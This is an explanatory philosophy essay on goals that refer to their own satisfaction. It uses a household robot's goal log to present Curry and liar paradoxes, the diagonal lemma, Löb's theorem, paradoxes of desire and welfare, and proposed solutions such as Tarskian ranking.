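# Goals that refer to their own satisfaction, and whether they make an agent's reasoning trivial

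## How a goal can refer to its own satisfaction

A self-referential goal is one whose content mentions its own satisfaction. "This goal is not satisfied" is an example, whereas "the kitchen floor is clean" is an ordinary goal. Self-referential goals are closely related to the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which historians usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. They matter for the theory of agents (people or programs that have goals and can reason about them) mainly because of goals of the form "if this goal is satisfied, then P". Starting from such a goal, a short argument appears to prove P, whatever P is, from principles that most people would accept without question. An agent that accepted the argument could prove both that the house is on fire and that it is not, so its reasoning would no longer be a guide to what it should do. According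 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), no solution to paradoxes of this family is generally accepted yet.

### Goals, satisfaction and verdicts

Suppose a household robot keeps a numbered log of its goals. Each line states one goal in a plain sentence, next to a space where the robot writes "met" once it judges the goal satisfied. Line 1 reads, "The kitchen floor is clean at noon."

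The satisfaction condition of this goal is the state of affairs the sentence describes, a clean floor at noon. The robot's verdict is the word "met" in the log. "Satisfied" refers to the state of the floor, not to the log. The verdict can be wrong or missing. If the camera lens has fogged over, the robot may write "met" when the floor is filthy. If the battery dies at 11:55, the floor may be clean at noon but the log entry blank.

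According to the satisfaction principle, the goal that p is satisfied if and only if p. Philosophers have mostly discussed this principle for desires. Pruss (2009), in *The liar paradox and desire*, lists it among the assumptions behind a paradox about two people's wishes. Jerzak (2018), in *Paradoxical Desires*, calls it the desire satisfaction schema and gives a possible counterexample. John wants to drink a beer, somebody hands him a poisoned one, and he drinks it and dies. He drank a beer, as he wanted to, yet it is odd to say that he got what he wanted. Jerzak responds by restricting the principle to a person's strongest desire, meaning the one whose content entails the content of all the others. If John could fairly complain about the poison, then his strongest desire was to drink an unpoisoned beer, and that desire was not satisfied.

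The beer example has less force for written goals. A householder who comes home to a clean floor with the varnish stripped off can rightly complain that line 1 was badly worded, but the sentence on line 1 did come true. So for goals in the log, the satisfaction principle is close to a definition of "satisfied".

This principle also has the same form as schema T, which the logician Alfred Tarski made central to the theory of truth. According to schema T, the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Jerzak warns against treating the two principles as one. If the word "beer" had meant what "red wine" means, the sentence "Beer is red" would have been true, but a person who wanted red wine would not therefore have wanted beer. That seems right for people. The robot is a limiting case because its goals are themselves sentences, and most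 of what logicians have proved about "true" also holds for "satisfied" in its log.

An agent has ordinary reasons to form goals about satisfaction. "Recharge once the goals on lines 1 to 6 are satisfied" is a sensible instruction. Jerzak mentions parents who want to give their daughter whatever she most wants for her birthday, without knowing what that is. The logician Thomas Bolander, whom Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed in *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, came to self-reference through practical work on agents that represent their own mental states. Agents need to do this to understand their role among other agents and, for instance, keep out of their way. Donald Perlis, in *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988), contends that any reasonable mechanism for commonsense reasoning must be able to express self-reference.

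Once such goals are allowed, a goal can refer to itself without anyone noticing. Suppose the householder adds the line "Every goal in this log is satisfied by midnight". That line is also a goal in the log, so it refers to its own satisfaction as well as that of the other goals.

### Direct naming and chance reference

The simplest way to make a goal refer to itself is to use a word like "this", or to label the goal and use the label inside it. Much self-reference of this sort is harmless, though many people at first think it must be illegitimate. Halbach (2023), in *Diagonalization*, compares the liar sentence with one that states how many times the letter "c" occurs in it, which anyone can check by counting. The goal "this goal has fewer than ten words" is also harmless. Banning the phrase "this goal" would exclude such harmless cases and still fail to exclude the problematic ones, because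 a goal can refer to itself without any such word.

A goal can refer to its own satisfaction by chance. The logician's stock example, as told in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference*, comes from an article by Tarski in *Scientific American*. A sentence printed in red on page 65 of the June 1969 issue describes the sentence printed in red on page 65 of that issue as false. The wording alone doesn't reveal the self-reference, so a reader has to look at the page to find it.

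In the robot's log this can happen through routine editing. Suppose line 3 reads "The dog sleeps on the sofa tonight", which a child has entered, and line 4, from a parent, reads "The goal on line 3 of the log is not satisfied". The parent's goal is about the dog. Then somebody deletes line 1, and every later line moves up by one. The parent's goal is now on line 3, so it requires that it not be satisfied itself, though its wording hasn't changed. Whether a sentence is paradoxical can also depend on the weather. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives the example "It is raining, and this sentence is false", which is paradoxical if it is raining and simply false otherwise.

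The reference can also run in a loop through several goals. Jerzak imagines two acquaintances, Mal and Ben. Mal's strongest desire is that Ben should not get what he most strongly desires; Ben's is that Mal should get what she most strongly desires. Write m for "Mal's strongest desire is satisfied" and b for "Ben's strongest desire is satisfied". By the satisfaction principle,

- m ↔ ¬b, because of what Mal wants,
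- b ↔ m, because of what Ben wants,

and so b ↔ ¬b: Ben gets what he wants exactly if he does not. (The sign ↔ means "if and only if", and ¬ means "not".) Yet neither desire is absurd taken alone. If Ben had instead wanted his friend Monika to get a job, Mal's desire would have been satisfied or frustrated in the usual way, depending on whether Monika got it. Pruss had described the same structure nine years earlier with a Malefa and a Bonnie, and he lists three things on which the contradiction rests: that the two people can have these desires, that the satisfaction principle is correct, and that classical logic applies. Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to give up at least one of them.

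Inspecting the robot's goals one at a time will not reveal a loop of this sort. Line 4 might read "the goal on line 5 is not satisfied" and line 5 "the goal on line 4 is satisfied", and each would pass. One has to examine the pattern of reference across the whole log. Logicians draw this pattern as a graph, with a dot for each sentence and an arrow from each sentence to any sentence it mentions. The liar is a single dot with an arrow back to itself, and the case of Mal and Ben is two dots with an arrow each way. Bolander's doctoral thesis, *Logiske teorier for introspektive agenter*, relates the difficulties of introspective agents to properties of such graphs. A loop alone does not show that anything is wrong, though. In another of Jerzak's cases, two parties each most want to dine wherever the other most wants to dine, and the only result is that neither knows where to go.

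### Self-reference by construction

Suppose a cautious designer forbids "this goal" and also forbids goals to mention line numbers. Self-reference is still available, provided the language can quote its own phrases. The recipe comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Take a phrase that lacks a subject, write it once in quotation marks, and then write it again without them. From "has three words" one gets

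> "has three words" has three words

which is true. Now apply the recipe to a phrase that describes the recipe:

> "yields a text of fewer than thirty words when appended to its own quotation" yields a text of fewer than thirty words when appended to its own quotation

This sentence describes the text produced by writing a certain phrase after its own quotation. That text is the displayed sentence itself. The sentence therefore describes itself as having fewer than thirty words, which is true because it has twenty-eight. It refers to itself without using "this" or a label. Replacing "a text of fewer than thirty words" with "an unsatisfied goal" in both places produces a goal whose satisfaction condition is that it is not satisfied. The same method works for any other property that the language can express.

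The indirect route through a phrase is necessary because, as the logician Zach points out, a sentence cannot contain itself in quotation marks. The quotation would be longer than the sentence containing it. Quine's construction quotes only half of the sentence, and the other half describes how to rebuild the whole.

The diagonal lemma is the exact version of this recipe, and it needs the idea of a formal system. A formal system consists of a precisely specified language, a stock of starting sentences (the axioms), and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last sentence on the list is the one that the list proves. In words, the diagonal lemma states that for every property of sentences that the language can express, there is a sentence for which the system proves: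 this sentence holds if and only if it has the property. In symbols, for every formula φ(v) with a blank v there is a sentence γ such that the system proves

γ ↔ φ("γ").

Such a γ is a fixed point of φ. The lemma holds for any system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic.

Halbach proves it in a toy system with two tools, quotation and substitution. For any expression e that contains the blank v, let dia("e") stand for the text one gets by putting the quotation of e into e's own blank. Now take the expression φ(dia(v)) and put its own quotation into its blank. The result is

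φ(dia("φ(dia(v))")).

This sentence, which we can call γ, applies φ to the text that dia("φ(dia(v))") names. That text is the result of filling the blank in φ(dia(v)) with the formula's own quotation, which the previous step showed is γ. The system can prove this by calculation, so it also proves that γ holds if and only if φ is true of γ.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel got the same effect in arithmetic, which has no quotation marks. He assigned a code number to every expression and showed that operations like substitution become calculations with numbers. An agent that can do arithmetic, or quote and edit strings of text, therefore has fixed points whether or not its designer wanted them. The fixed point is only provably equivalent to a statement about itself, which is weaker than being about itself, but the equivalence is enough for every argument about what the agent can prove.

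The lemma produces fixed points for properties that the language can express, so it produces goals about satisfaction only if the language has a word for "satisfied" that it can apply to quoted goals. The lemma shows that such a sentence exists in the language. It does not put the sentence in the log, but an agent free to adopt any goal it can state is free to adopt this one. An agent whose goals are not sentences might still be able to have a goal of this kind. Jerzak cites a result by Bruno Whittle that a version of the diagonal lemma also holds for the things people believe and desire, if those things have a structure like that of sentences.

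### The provability predicate and four goals

Suppose the robot reasons in a formal system whose axioms include facts about the house and the robot's sensor readings. A mechanical check can determine whether a given list of sentences is a proof, so "there is a proof of p in the system" is a claim about finite strings of symbols. A system that can represent strings, or their code numbers, can express that claim. The formula that expresses it is the provability predicate, and logicians write □p for "p has a proof in the system".

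A reasonable provability predicate meets three conditions. First, whenever the system proves p, it also proves □p. Second, the system proves that if □(p → q) and □p, then □q, where → means "if … then". This says that a conclusion drawn from provable premises is also provable. Third, the system proves that if □p, then □□p. The conditions do not include the reflection principle, which is the schema "if □p, then p" and says that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem severely limits which instances of this schema a system can prove.

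Satisfying a goal, proving that it is satisfied, and recording it as "met" in the log are three different things. If the floor is clean in a room where the robot has no sensor, the goal is satisfied but no proof exists. There may also be a proof that the robot has not had time to find, in which case the log has no verdict yet.

We can use this vocabulary to write four goals that look much alike. Here g is the goal itself, and Sat(g) abbreviates "g is satisfied". The last column gives an entry that would have the stated form if it appeared in the described place in the robot's log.

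| Goal | What it requires | Fixed point | How it might turn up in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar goal | This goal is not satisfied | g ↔ ¬Sat(g) | "No goal in this log is satisfied", as the only entry |
| Truth-teller goal | This goal is satisfied | g ↔ Sat(g) | "Every goal in this log is satisfied", when all the others are |
| Curry goal | If this goal is satisfied, then P | g ↔ (Sat(g) → P) | "If the goal on line 3 is satisfied, the robot gets a new battery", on line 3 |
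| Provability goal | It is proved that this goal is satisfied | g ↔ □Sat(g) | "There is a proof that the goal on line 9 is satisfied", on line 9 |

The Curry goal is named after the logician Haskell Curry, who published the underlying paradox in 1942. The liar goal is in effect a special case of it. In classical logic "if A, then P" amounts to "not A, or P", so when P is plainly false, such as 0 = 1, the Curry goal requires the same thing as the liar goal. The truth-teller goal and the provability goal differ by a single □, but the answer is not the same for both.

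### Consistency, soundness and triviality

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. In classical logic, a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, so a sound system is always consistent. But a consistent system can be unsound, because its claims can fit together without matching the facts. For example, a robot with a fogged lens may hold a coherent set of beliefs in which the floor is clean, while the floor is actually dirty.

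A theory is trivial if it contains every sentence of its language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) also calls such a theory "absolutely inconsistent". In classical logic, a single contradiction makes a theory trivial. If the robot has proved both "the floor is clean" and "the floor is not clean", it can use classical logic to prove any other sentence in its language.

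1. The floor is clean.
2. So the floor is clean or the oven is off. (An "or" statement needs only one true half.)
3. The floor is not clean.
4. So the oven is off. (One half of line 2 has failed, so the other must hold.)

The proof used no sensor reading from the oven, and the same four lines would have proved that the oven is on. This is why logicians treat a contradiction anywhere in a classical system as fatal to the whole system. Paraconsistent logics reject the inference at line 4, so a theory can contain a contradiction without containing every statement. Rejecting that inference does not solve the problem of the Curry goal, because the argument from that goal derives P without using "not" at any step.

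The everyday sense of "trivial" is easy to confuse with the logical one. Suppose line 7 of the log reads, "The word 'met' stands beside line 7." The robot satisfies this goal by writing "met" beside line 7, which takes no effort and changes nothing in the house except the log entry. This is vacuous satisfaction: a goal is met without effort and with no effect on the world beyond the verdict. A log full of such goals might well annoy a householder, but the robot's beliefs could all be true, and it would be no more able to prove that the oven is off than it was before. Triviality is a condition of a whole body of beliefs, and a robot in that condition could prove both that the oven is off and that it is on, however hard its goals were to achieve. Line 7 also differs from the truth-teller goal, because the robot can satisfy line 7 by writing a word in the log, whereas the truth-teller goal requires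 its own satisfaction, and writing "met" beside it only records a verdict.

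## The argument that such goals prove anything

A single Curry goal is enough to make a robot's reasoning trivial, and the proof takes six steps. Suppose the goal on line 8 of the log is "If the goal on line 8 is satisfied, the stove is off." The robot has no sensor on the stove, but it can still reason as follows.

1. Suppose the goal on line 8 is satisfied.
2. Then what it requires is the case: if the goal on line 8 is satisfied, the stove is off. (Satisfaction principle)
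3. So the stove is off. (Modus ponens, from steps 1 and 2)
4. Therefore, if the goal on line 8 is satisfied, the stove is off. (Conditional proof, from steps 1 to 3)
5. Step 4 is word for word what line 8 requires, so the goal on line 8 is satisfied. (Satisfaction principle)
6. So the stove is off. (Modus ponens, from steps 4 and 5)

Modus ponens lets one infer "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". Conditional proof lets one suppose A, derive B, and then assert "if A, then B" without supposing A any longer. People use it whenever they work out what would happen if a train were late. The argument uses the satisfaction principle twice. Step 2 goes from "the goal is satisfied" to what the goal requires, and step 5 goes in the opposite direction.

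Step 3 uses the supposition twice, once directly and once through step 2, but step 4 treats it as a single supposition. Logicians call this contraction. Some replies to the paradox reject it, although it looks harmless.

A truth table confirms the result. Here s stands for "the goal on line 8 is satisfied" and P for "the stove is off". The satisfaction principle gives s ↔ (s → P). If s is false, then s → P is true, because a classical conditional with a false first half is true. But then the principle makes s true, so s cannot be false. If s is true, then s → P is also true, and so is P. The principle therefore holds only in the row where the goal is satisfied and the stove is off.

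Even if the stove happens to be off, this argument should not be able to prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a friend says, "If what I'm saying using this very sentence is true, then time is infinite." Time may be infinite, but it is incredible that the friend's remark should establish it. The same six steps also work for a goal that ends "the stove is on". A robot with both goals in its language can therefore prove a contradiction, from which every other sentence follows in classical logic. The single goal "If this goal is satisfied, then every sentence is true" would also be enough to prove every sentence. The robot doesn't have to adopt the goal or try to achieve it. It only has to be able to state the goal and apply the satisfaction principle to it.

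The argument in this form dates from 1955, when Peter Geach and Martin Löb each published a version about truth. Löb credited his to a referee, later identified as Leon Henkin, who had noticed that the method of Löb's proof about provability produces a paradox in ordinary language.

### The same conclusion from the robot's verdicts

A designer might respond by deleting the word "satisfied" from the robot's language. The robot would then have only its log, in which it writes "met" beside some lines. It needs two principles to make use of the log:

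- Recording: once the robot has proved what a line requires, it writes "met" beside that line, and it can tell that it has done so.
- Accuracy: if "met" ever stands beside a line, then what the line requires is the case.

These assume less than the satisfaction principle does. Recording applies only to what the robot has proved outright. It doesn't cover what the robot has derived under a supposition, or the many goals that may come true without the robot ever proving that they have. But suppose line 10 reads, "If 'met' ever stands beside line 10, the stove is off."

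1. Suppose "met" at some time stands beside line 10.
2. Then what line 10 requires is the case: if "met" ever stands beside line 10, the stove is off. (Accuracy)
3. So the stove is off. (Modus ponens)
4. Therefore, if "met" ever stands beside line 10, the stove is off. (Conditional proof)
5. The robot has now proved what line 10 requires, so it writes "met" beside it. (Recording)
6. So the stove is off. (Modus ponens, from steps 4 and 5)

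This is a version of the paradox of the Knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague, and independently John Myhill, published in 1960. The original is about what somebody knows or could know. The Curry argument works as long as the claim that a sentence is true implies the sentence, and anyone who has proved the sentence may assert that claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, the sentence and the claim don't have to be fully equivalent.

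Unlike the first version, the version with verdicts lets an outsider check how it goes wrong. If the stove is on when the robot reaches step 5 and writes "met" beside line 10, what line 10 requires is false and the verdict is mistaken. The premise that failed is accuracy, and it failed because the robot relied on it. A robot with some doubt about its verdicts would have stopped at step 2 and left the line blank. The conditional on line 10 would then have been true, because its first half would have been false, and the log would have had no error there. So the argument shows that a robot which follows the recording rule, reasons with these two rules for "if" and believes its verdicts are accurate will believe whatever line 10 ends with, even if it is false. If "provable" replaces "'met' ever stands beside", accuracy becomes the reflection principle, where Löb's theorem applies.

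### Why removing negation does not help

Many attempts to deal with the liar sentence change the logic of "not". Paraconsistent logics do this, as do logics that deny that every sentence is either true or not true. Neither change affects the two derivations above, because they don't contain "not". For this reason, Geach argued in 1955 that anyone who wants to keep the naive principles about truth has to revise the elementary rules for "if", and that "a queer sort of negation" would not be enough.

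In the same year, the philosopher A. N. Prior added that even the paradoxes about negation use only the two features of "not" that it shares with "if".

| | "not A" | "if A, then P" |
|---|---|---|
| Combined with A, it gives P | because a contradiction implies everything | by modus ponens |
| If A leads to it, it holds outright | because a supposition that refutes itself is false | by contraction and conditional proof |

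In either column, the argument starts with a sentence S that is equivalent to the column's top entry with S in place of A. If we suppose S, the equivalence gives us that entry. By the second row, the entry then holds even without supposing S. The equivalence now gives us S, and the first row gives us P. The "not" column yields the liar argument, and the "if" column yields the Curry argument.

A three-valued logic shows how a treatment that copes with the liar can still fail here. In the system of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a sentence has the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½. The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, so the liar goal can have the value ½. A conditional has the value 1 if its second half is at least as true as its first, and otherwise falls short of 1 by the difference between them. Suppose the stove is on, so that "the stove is off" has the value 0. The Curry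 goal can then also have the value ½, and all seems well. But consider a longer goal:

> If this goal is satisfied, then, if this goal is satisfied, the stove is off.

If its value is 1, the inner conditional has the value 0, and so does the whole. If its value is 0, the whole has the value 1. If its value is ½, the inner conditional has the value ½ and the whole has the value 1. No value fits, so the stove cannot be on. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this observation to Moh Shaw-Kwei in 1954. It also reports that several prominent paraconsistent logics become trivial when combined with Curry sentences. Revising logic may still be the right reply, but the revision has to change the rules for "if".

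### Two people who want ordinary things

So far every goal has been a sentence that only a logician would write, and it is tempting to conclude that a sensible agent will never meet the problem. Jerzak's Mal, who most wants Ben's strongest desire frustrated, and Ben, who most wants hers satisfied, are the answer to this. With m again for "Mal's strongest desire is satisfied", the reasoning runs step by step like this:

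1. Suppose m. Then Ben's desire is not satisfied, because that is what Mal wants.
2. Ben wants only that Mal's desire be satisfied, so if his is not satisfied, neither is hers. That contradicts the supposition, so m is false.
3. Since Mal's desire is not satisfied, Ben's must be, because she wanted only that it should not be.
4. But if Ben's desire is satisfied, so is Mal's. So m is true after all.

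Step 2 proves that m is false, and step 4 proves that it is true. In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction, including "the stove is off".

Jerzak stresses that this is a contradiction about the world, not a case of someone wanting incompatible things. A person may want a third glass of wine and also want not to drink it, which is uncomfortable but not a contradiction of this kind. There are also good grounds for ascribing a desire like Mal's to someone. Suppose she swats away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications. If he wants ice cream, she tries to keep it from him, and if he wanted macaroons instead, she would go after the macaroons. Only a desire about his desires, rather than about ice cream, predicts this.

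Pruss built his version for a similar reason. The usual example was a person whose only desire is to have no satisfied desires, which he thought so weird that one might doubt whether anyone could have such a desire. In his version, Malefa wants only that none of Bonnie's desires be satisfied, and Bonnie wants only that all of Malefa's be satisfied. Since one might object that nobody has just one desire, he noted that the example also works with their strongest, most intense or most recently acquired desires.

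The contradiction between Mal and Ben relies on "not", so an unusual theory of negation might avoid it. Such a theory would not help with the next case, which makes a small change to Jerzak's pair to put it in the Curry form. Ben is a child, and he most wants his mother to get what she most wants. His mother is nervous about fires. What she most wants is that Ben get what he most wants only if the stove is off. Let m now stand for "the mother's strongest desire is satisfied", and read "only if" as the classical conditional b → P.

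1. Suppose Ben's strongest desire is satisfied (b).
2. Then his mother's is satisfied (m), since that is what he wants. (Satisfaction principle)
3. Then b → P, since that is what she wants. (Satisfaction principle)
4. So the stove is off. (Modus ponens, from steps 1 and 3)
5. Therefore b → P. (Conditional proof, from steps 1 to 4)
6. That is what the mother wants, so her desire is satisfied. (Satisfaction principle)
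7. That is what Ben wants, so his desire is satisfied. (Satisfaction principle)
8. So the stove is off. (Modus ponens, from steps 5 and 7)

Neither of them wants anything odd, and neither desire refers to itself. If the stove is off, there is no difficulty, and both get what they want. If it is on, the mother's desire amounts to wanting Ben not to get his way, and the pair are in the same position as Mal and Ben. Presumably, someone would have to check the stove to find out which case holds.

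### Prior's family of paradoxes

Desires of this kind belong to a larger group that Prior described in "On a Family of Paradoxes" (1961), which Bartlett reprinted in *Reflexivity* (1992). Prior starts from Epimenides, a Cretan who says that nothing a Cretan says is the case. His argument applies equally to a log that contains the goal "No goal in this log is satisfied". If no goal in the log were satisfied, this one would be, so some goal in the log is satisfied. It cannot be this one, which is satisfied only if no goal in the log is. So the log contains at least one other goal that is satisfied.

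It is strange that this can be proved, since a householder can surely write "No goal in this log is satisfied" on the first page of an empty log and then stop. Prior argues that if no Cretan says anything else, Epimenides fails to say that nothing a Cretan says is the case, whatever noises he makes. By the same reasoning, the householder has written the words but has not given the robot that goal.

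Prior also discusses an example from L. Jonathan Cohen, in which a policeman testifies that nothing the prisoner says is true, and the prisoner says that something the policeman says is true. This has the same pattern as the case of Mal and Ben. It follows logically that at least one of the two must say something else. If neither does, then one of them has failed to say what he seemed to say, but we can't tell by logic alone which one.

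A puzzle from the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan makes this harder to accept. Of four speakers, two state simple truths of arithmetic, a third says that 2 and 2 are 5, and the fourth says that exactly as many truths as falsehoods are being uttered. If the fourth is right, there are three truths and one falsehood, so he is wrong, but if he is wrong, there are two of each, so he is right. Prior's logic gives no more reason to say that the fourth speaker has failed to say anything than to say this of the person who said that 1 and 1 are 2, even though one would like to pick the fourth. Prior remarks that the answer might depend on who speaks first, and admits he would like "a little more favouritism" than that.

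Prior needs no separate principle about truth or satisfaction. For him, "x says truly that p" is short for "x says that p, and p", so restricting the word "satisfied" would not block his proofs. The proofs also work for believing, hoping and fearing, and a fear that Peter is ill is about Peter, not about a sentence. That makes it hard to blame the problem on language. However, Prior's results are only conditional. They prove that certain combinations of sayings or goals cannot occur, and as long as one accepts this, nothing becomes trivial.

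### A man who wants his life to go badly

The same structure has caused trouble for the ethical theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines a man, also called Epimenides, who has two desires. He wants an apple, with intensity 5, and does not get it. He also wants his life to go badly, with intensity 10. On a simple version of the theory, a satisfied desire adds its intensity to the value of his life and a frustrated one subtracts it.

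- If the second desire is satisfied, his life is worth 10 − 5 = 5. It goes well, so the desire is not satisfied.
- If the second desire is frustrated, his life is worth −10 − 5 = −15. It goes badly, so the desire is satisfied.

Bradley also shows that banning desires about one's whole life would not help, because one person whose desires change overnight can fill the roles of both Mal and Ben. Suppose someone lives for two days and has one desire on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. If Tuesday's desire is satisfied, Tuesday goes well and Wednesday doesn't. But then Wednesday's desire is frustrated, which means that Tuesday did not go well. Assuming that Tuesday's desire is frustrated also leads to a contradiction.

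The philosopher Chris Heathwood, who defends the desire theory, replied that everyone has this problem. A person can want his frustrated desires to outweigh his satisfied ones, and this leads to the same contradiction without any theory of welfare. Bradley answers that the two desires differ. Wanting one's life to go badly seems possible, and it becomes paradoxical only if the desire theory is true. He counts this against the theory. That seems a fair objection to a theory of welfare, which one can drop. It is less useful to a designer whose robot keeps a daily score, adding points for satisfied goals and subtracting them for failures. Suppose one goal is "Today's score is below zero", worth 10 points, and another goal, worth 5, has failed. The arithmetic is the same as in Bradley's case, but the scoring rule is true by definition, so the designer can't reject it as false, even though it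 gives no score on such a day.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, defends the desire theory by letting satisfaction come in degrees. His example is a person whose other desires contribute −6 and who wants, with intensity 10, to be badly off. If satisfaction is all or nothing, his welfare is 4 if the desire is satisfied and −16 if it is not, and each answer refutes itself. Suppose instead that a desire can be satisfied to any degree from −1 (completely frustrated) to 1 (completely satisfied), and that the desire to be badly off is satisfied to a lower degree the better off he is. In Skow's simplest version welfare W lies between −M and M, and the degree of satisfaction is −W/M. Then

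W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M), and so W = −6M/(M + 10).

With M = 20, for instance, his welfare is −4 and the desire is satisfied to degree 0.2, which is consistent because −6 + 10 × 0.2 = −4. The straight-line formula isn't essential. The total on the right falls as welfare rises, and if it falls without jumps, the two sides must be equal at some point.

This removes the contradiction from Skow's example and allows people to want to be badly off, as they apparently can. Skow considers denying that such desires exist, but finds this strained. No paradox arises if someone wants the peanuts he is eating with intensity 20 and wants to be badly off with intensity 10. But as he fills up, his desire for peanuts weakens. On that view, once its intensity falls below 10, his desire to be badly off would have to vanish, although nothing else about him had changed.

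Skow acknowledges that, on his solution, nobody can have a desire to be badly off that is fully satisfied whenever welfare is below zero and not satisfied at all otherwise. He doubts that anyone has such sharply bounded desires, and people may well be poor judges of whether they do. But a written goal can have exactly this form, since "Today's score is below zero" is either true at midnight or it isn't. Skow also gives up the satisfaction principle, since in his theory the content of a desire no longer fixes when it is satisfied. He suspects that a runner who wanted to finish a marathon in three hours and took 3:01 has satisfied the desire to some degree, although it is false that he finished in three hours. This is believable for desires, but the principle was close to a definition for goals in a log.

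### What a reply must deny

The Curry arguments are valid in classical logic, so anyone who rejects their conclusion has to give up at least one of the following:

- The agent can have the goal, or the agents can have the combination of goals. Prior's arguments put the most pressure on this premise.
- If a goal is satisfied, then what it requires is the case. In the version with verdicts the corresponding premise is accuracy.
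- If what a goal requires is the case, then the goal is satisfied. The corresponding premise for verdicts is recording.
- Conditional proof is valid. Jerzak gives up this rule, along with the matching rule for "not", and keeps the goals and the satisfaction principle.
- A supposition that an argument has used twice counts as one supposition (contraction).
- Modus ponens is valid.

The contradictions in the original Mal and Ben example and in Bradley's Epimenides example also depend on the classical rules for "not", and Bradley's depends on a theory of welfare as well. They can therefore also be avoided by rejecting those rules or, in Bradley's example, that theory. Neither response works for the goal on line 8 or for the mother and her child.

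## Restricting the goals, the principle or the logic

Philosophers have replied to the Curry argument in three main ways. Some deny that an agent can have the goals the argument depends on. Others accept the goals and classical logic, but restrict the satisfaction principle. Still others keep the goals and the principle, but weaken the logic.

### Denying that the goals exist

The simplest way to restrict the goals is to deny that anyone ever has a desire about whether a desire is satisfied. Jerzak calls this the intrinsic version, because it rules out such desires whatever anyone else wants. It leaves logic and the satisfaction principle unchanged. On this view, Mal, who seemed to want Ben's strongest desire frustrated, must want something more ordinary, perhaps that Ben get neither ice cream nor the job.

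Jerzak objects that no account of what desires are gives a reason for this ban. On some accounts, to desire something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence in an inner "language of thought". People can believe that somebody's desire is satisfied, so this language has a sentence for it. It would be odd if they could believe that sentence but never want it to be true. On other accounts, a desire is whatever best explains and predicts what a person does, and we can predict how Mal behaves only by attributing to Mal a desire about Ben's desires.

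A defender might still hope that the content of a desire cannot refer to itself, since it would then have to contain itself as a part. The result by Bruno Whittle that Jerzak cites removes this hope if contents have parts arranged like those of a sentence. The method resembles Quine's. Choose some simple content Z, such as that 0 = 0. For any content p, let d(p) be the content one gets by replacing every Z in p with p itself. Now take the content

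Sat(d(Z)) → P,

where P does not contain Z, and apply d to it. The result is

Sat(d(Sat(d(Z)) → P)) → P.

The part after the first "Sat" describes the result of applying d to the original content, and that result is the whole displayed content. So the displayed content is that if it is itself satisfied, then P. It contains only a shorter content and the operation d, not itself. Denying that d exists is an unpromising reply, because d is a search-and-replace operation that a short computer program could carry out.

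A more careful denial says that Mal or Ben can have the desire described, but not both at once. Jerzak calls this the relational version, and Prior treated Epimenides in the same way. Classical logic and the satisfaction principle together imply that the combination cannot occur. Jerzak considers a case in which it is about to occur. Suppose that Ben most wants his friend Monika to get a job, and Mal most wants Ben not to get what he most wants. Ben then forgets about Monika, comes to admire Mal, and hopes that Mal gets whatever she most wants. According to the relational view, either Mal then loses her desire, although nothing else about her has changed, or Ben fails to form a desire that he would have formed if Mal had most wanted a glass of wine.

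Many philosophers already accept that what people think can depend on their surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a substance XYZ takes the place of H2O. The inhabitants have thoughts about XYZ, even if they are inwardly just like people on Earth. Jerzak accepts this, but points out that Putnam could explain the difference, since people on Earth have never come into contact with XYZ. But Mal knows Ben and knows what a desire is, and the only reason to deny that she has her desire is that having it leads to a contradiction. This is a serious objection to a theory of desire, which ought to explain why people have the desires they do.

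This is less serious for the designer of a robot, who can decide which goals the robot accepts. But the designer then needs a rule for refusing goals, and Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, argued that no rule of this sort can pick out exactly the bad cases. Suppose Jones makes the ordinary political remark that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Suppose also that Nixon said, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, and that Jones has said nothing else on the subject. Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false, even though its wording and meaning would be the same if Nixon had kept quiet. Kripke concluded that ordinary statements about truth are "risky", because they can become paradoxical if the facts are unfavorable enough.

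To be safe, a designer could refuse every goal that mentions satisfaction, but this would also exclude "Recharge once the goals on lines 1 to 6 are satisfied". Keeping bad goals out of the log would not be enough either, because the Curry argument works for any goal the robot can state, even if the robot never adopts it. The designer also has to limit what the robot may infer about goals it has only stated.

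### Ranking the goals

The best-known way to limit the principle comes from Tarski's work on truth. Applied to goals, it replaces the single word "satisfied" with a series of numbered words. A goal of rank 0 does not use any of them. A goal of rank 1 may use "satisfied₀", a goal of rank 2 may also use "satisfied₁", and so on. The satisfaction principle becomes a series of principles, one for each number n:

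If g has rank n or lower, then Satₙ(g) ↔ g.

A goal of rank higher than n is never satisfiedₙ.

This still allows self-reference, and the diagonal lemma still produces a Curry goal g with g ↔ (Sat₀(g) → P). But g uses the word "satisfied₀", so its rank is 1 and it is not satisfied₀. The conditional is therefore true because its first half is false, and g is satisfied₁ whether or not P is true. The derivation stops at step 5, where the robot would infer "the goal is satisfied₀" from "what the goal requires is the case".

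Whittle (2022), in *The Iterative Solution to Paradoxes for Propositions*, gives a reason for having ranks that goes beyond avoiding contradictions. He arranges properties in layers, as set theorists arrange sets, so that a property applies only to things from earlier layers. Consider the property of applying to oneself. Without layers, whether or not this property applies to itself, the only explanation would be that very fact, and it seems impossible for a fact to explain itself. With layers, the property doesn't apply to itself because it applies only to things from layers earlier than its own. Whittle admits that on his account no proposition can be about absolutely all propositions. He thinks this is acceptable because set theory has similar limits, which most people have come to accept.

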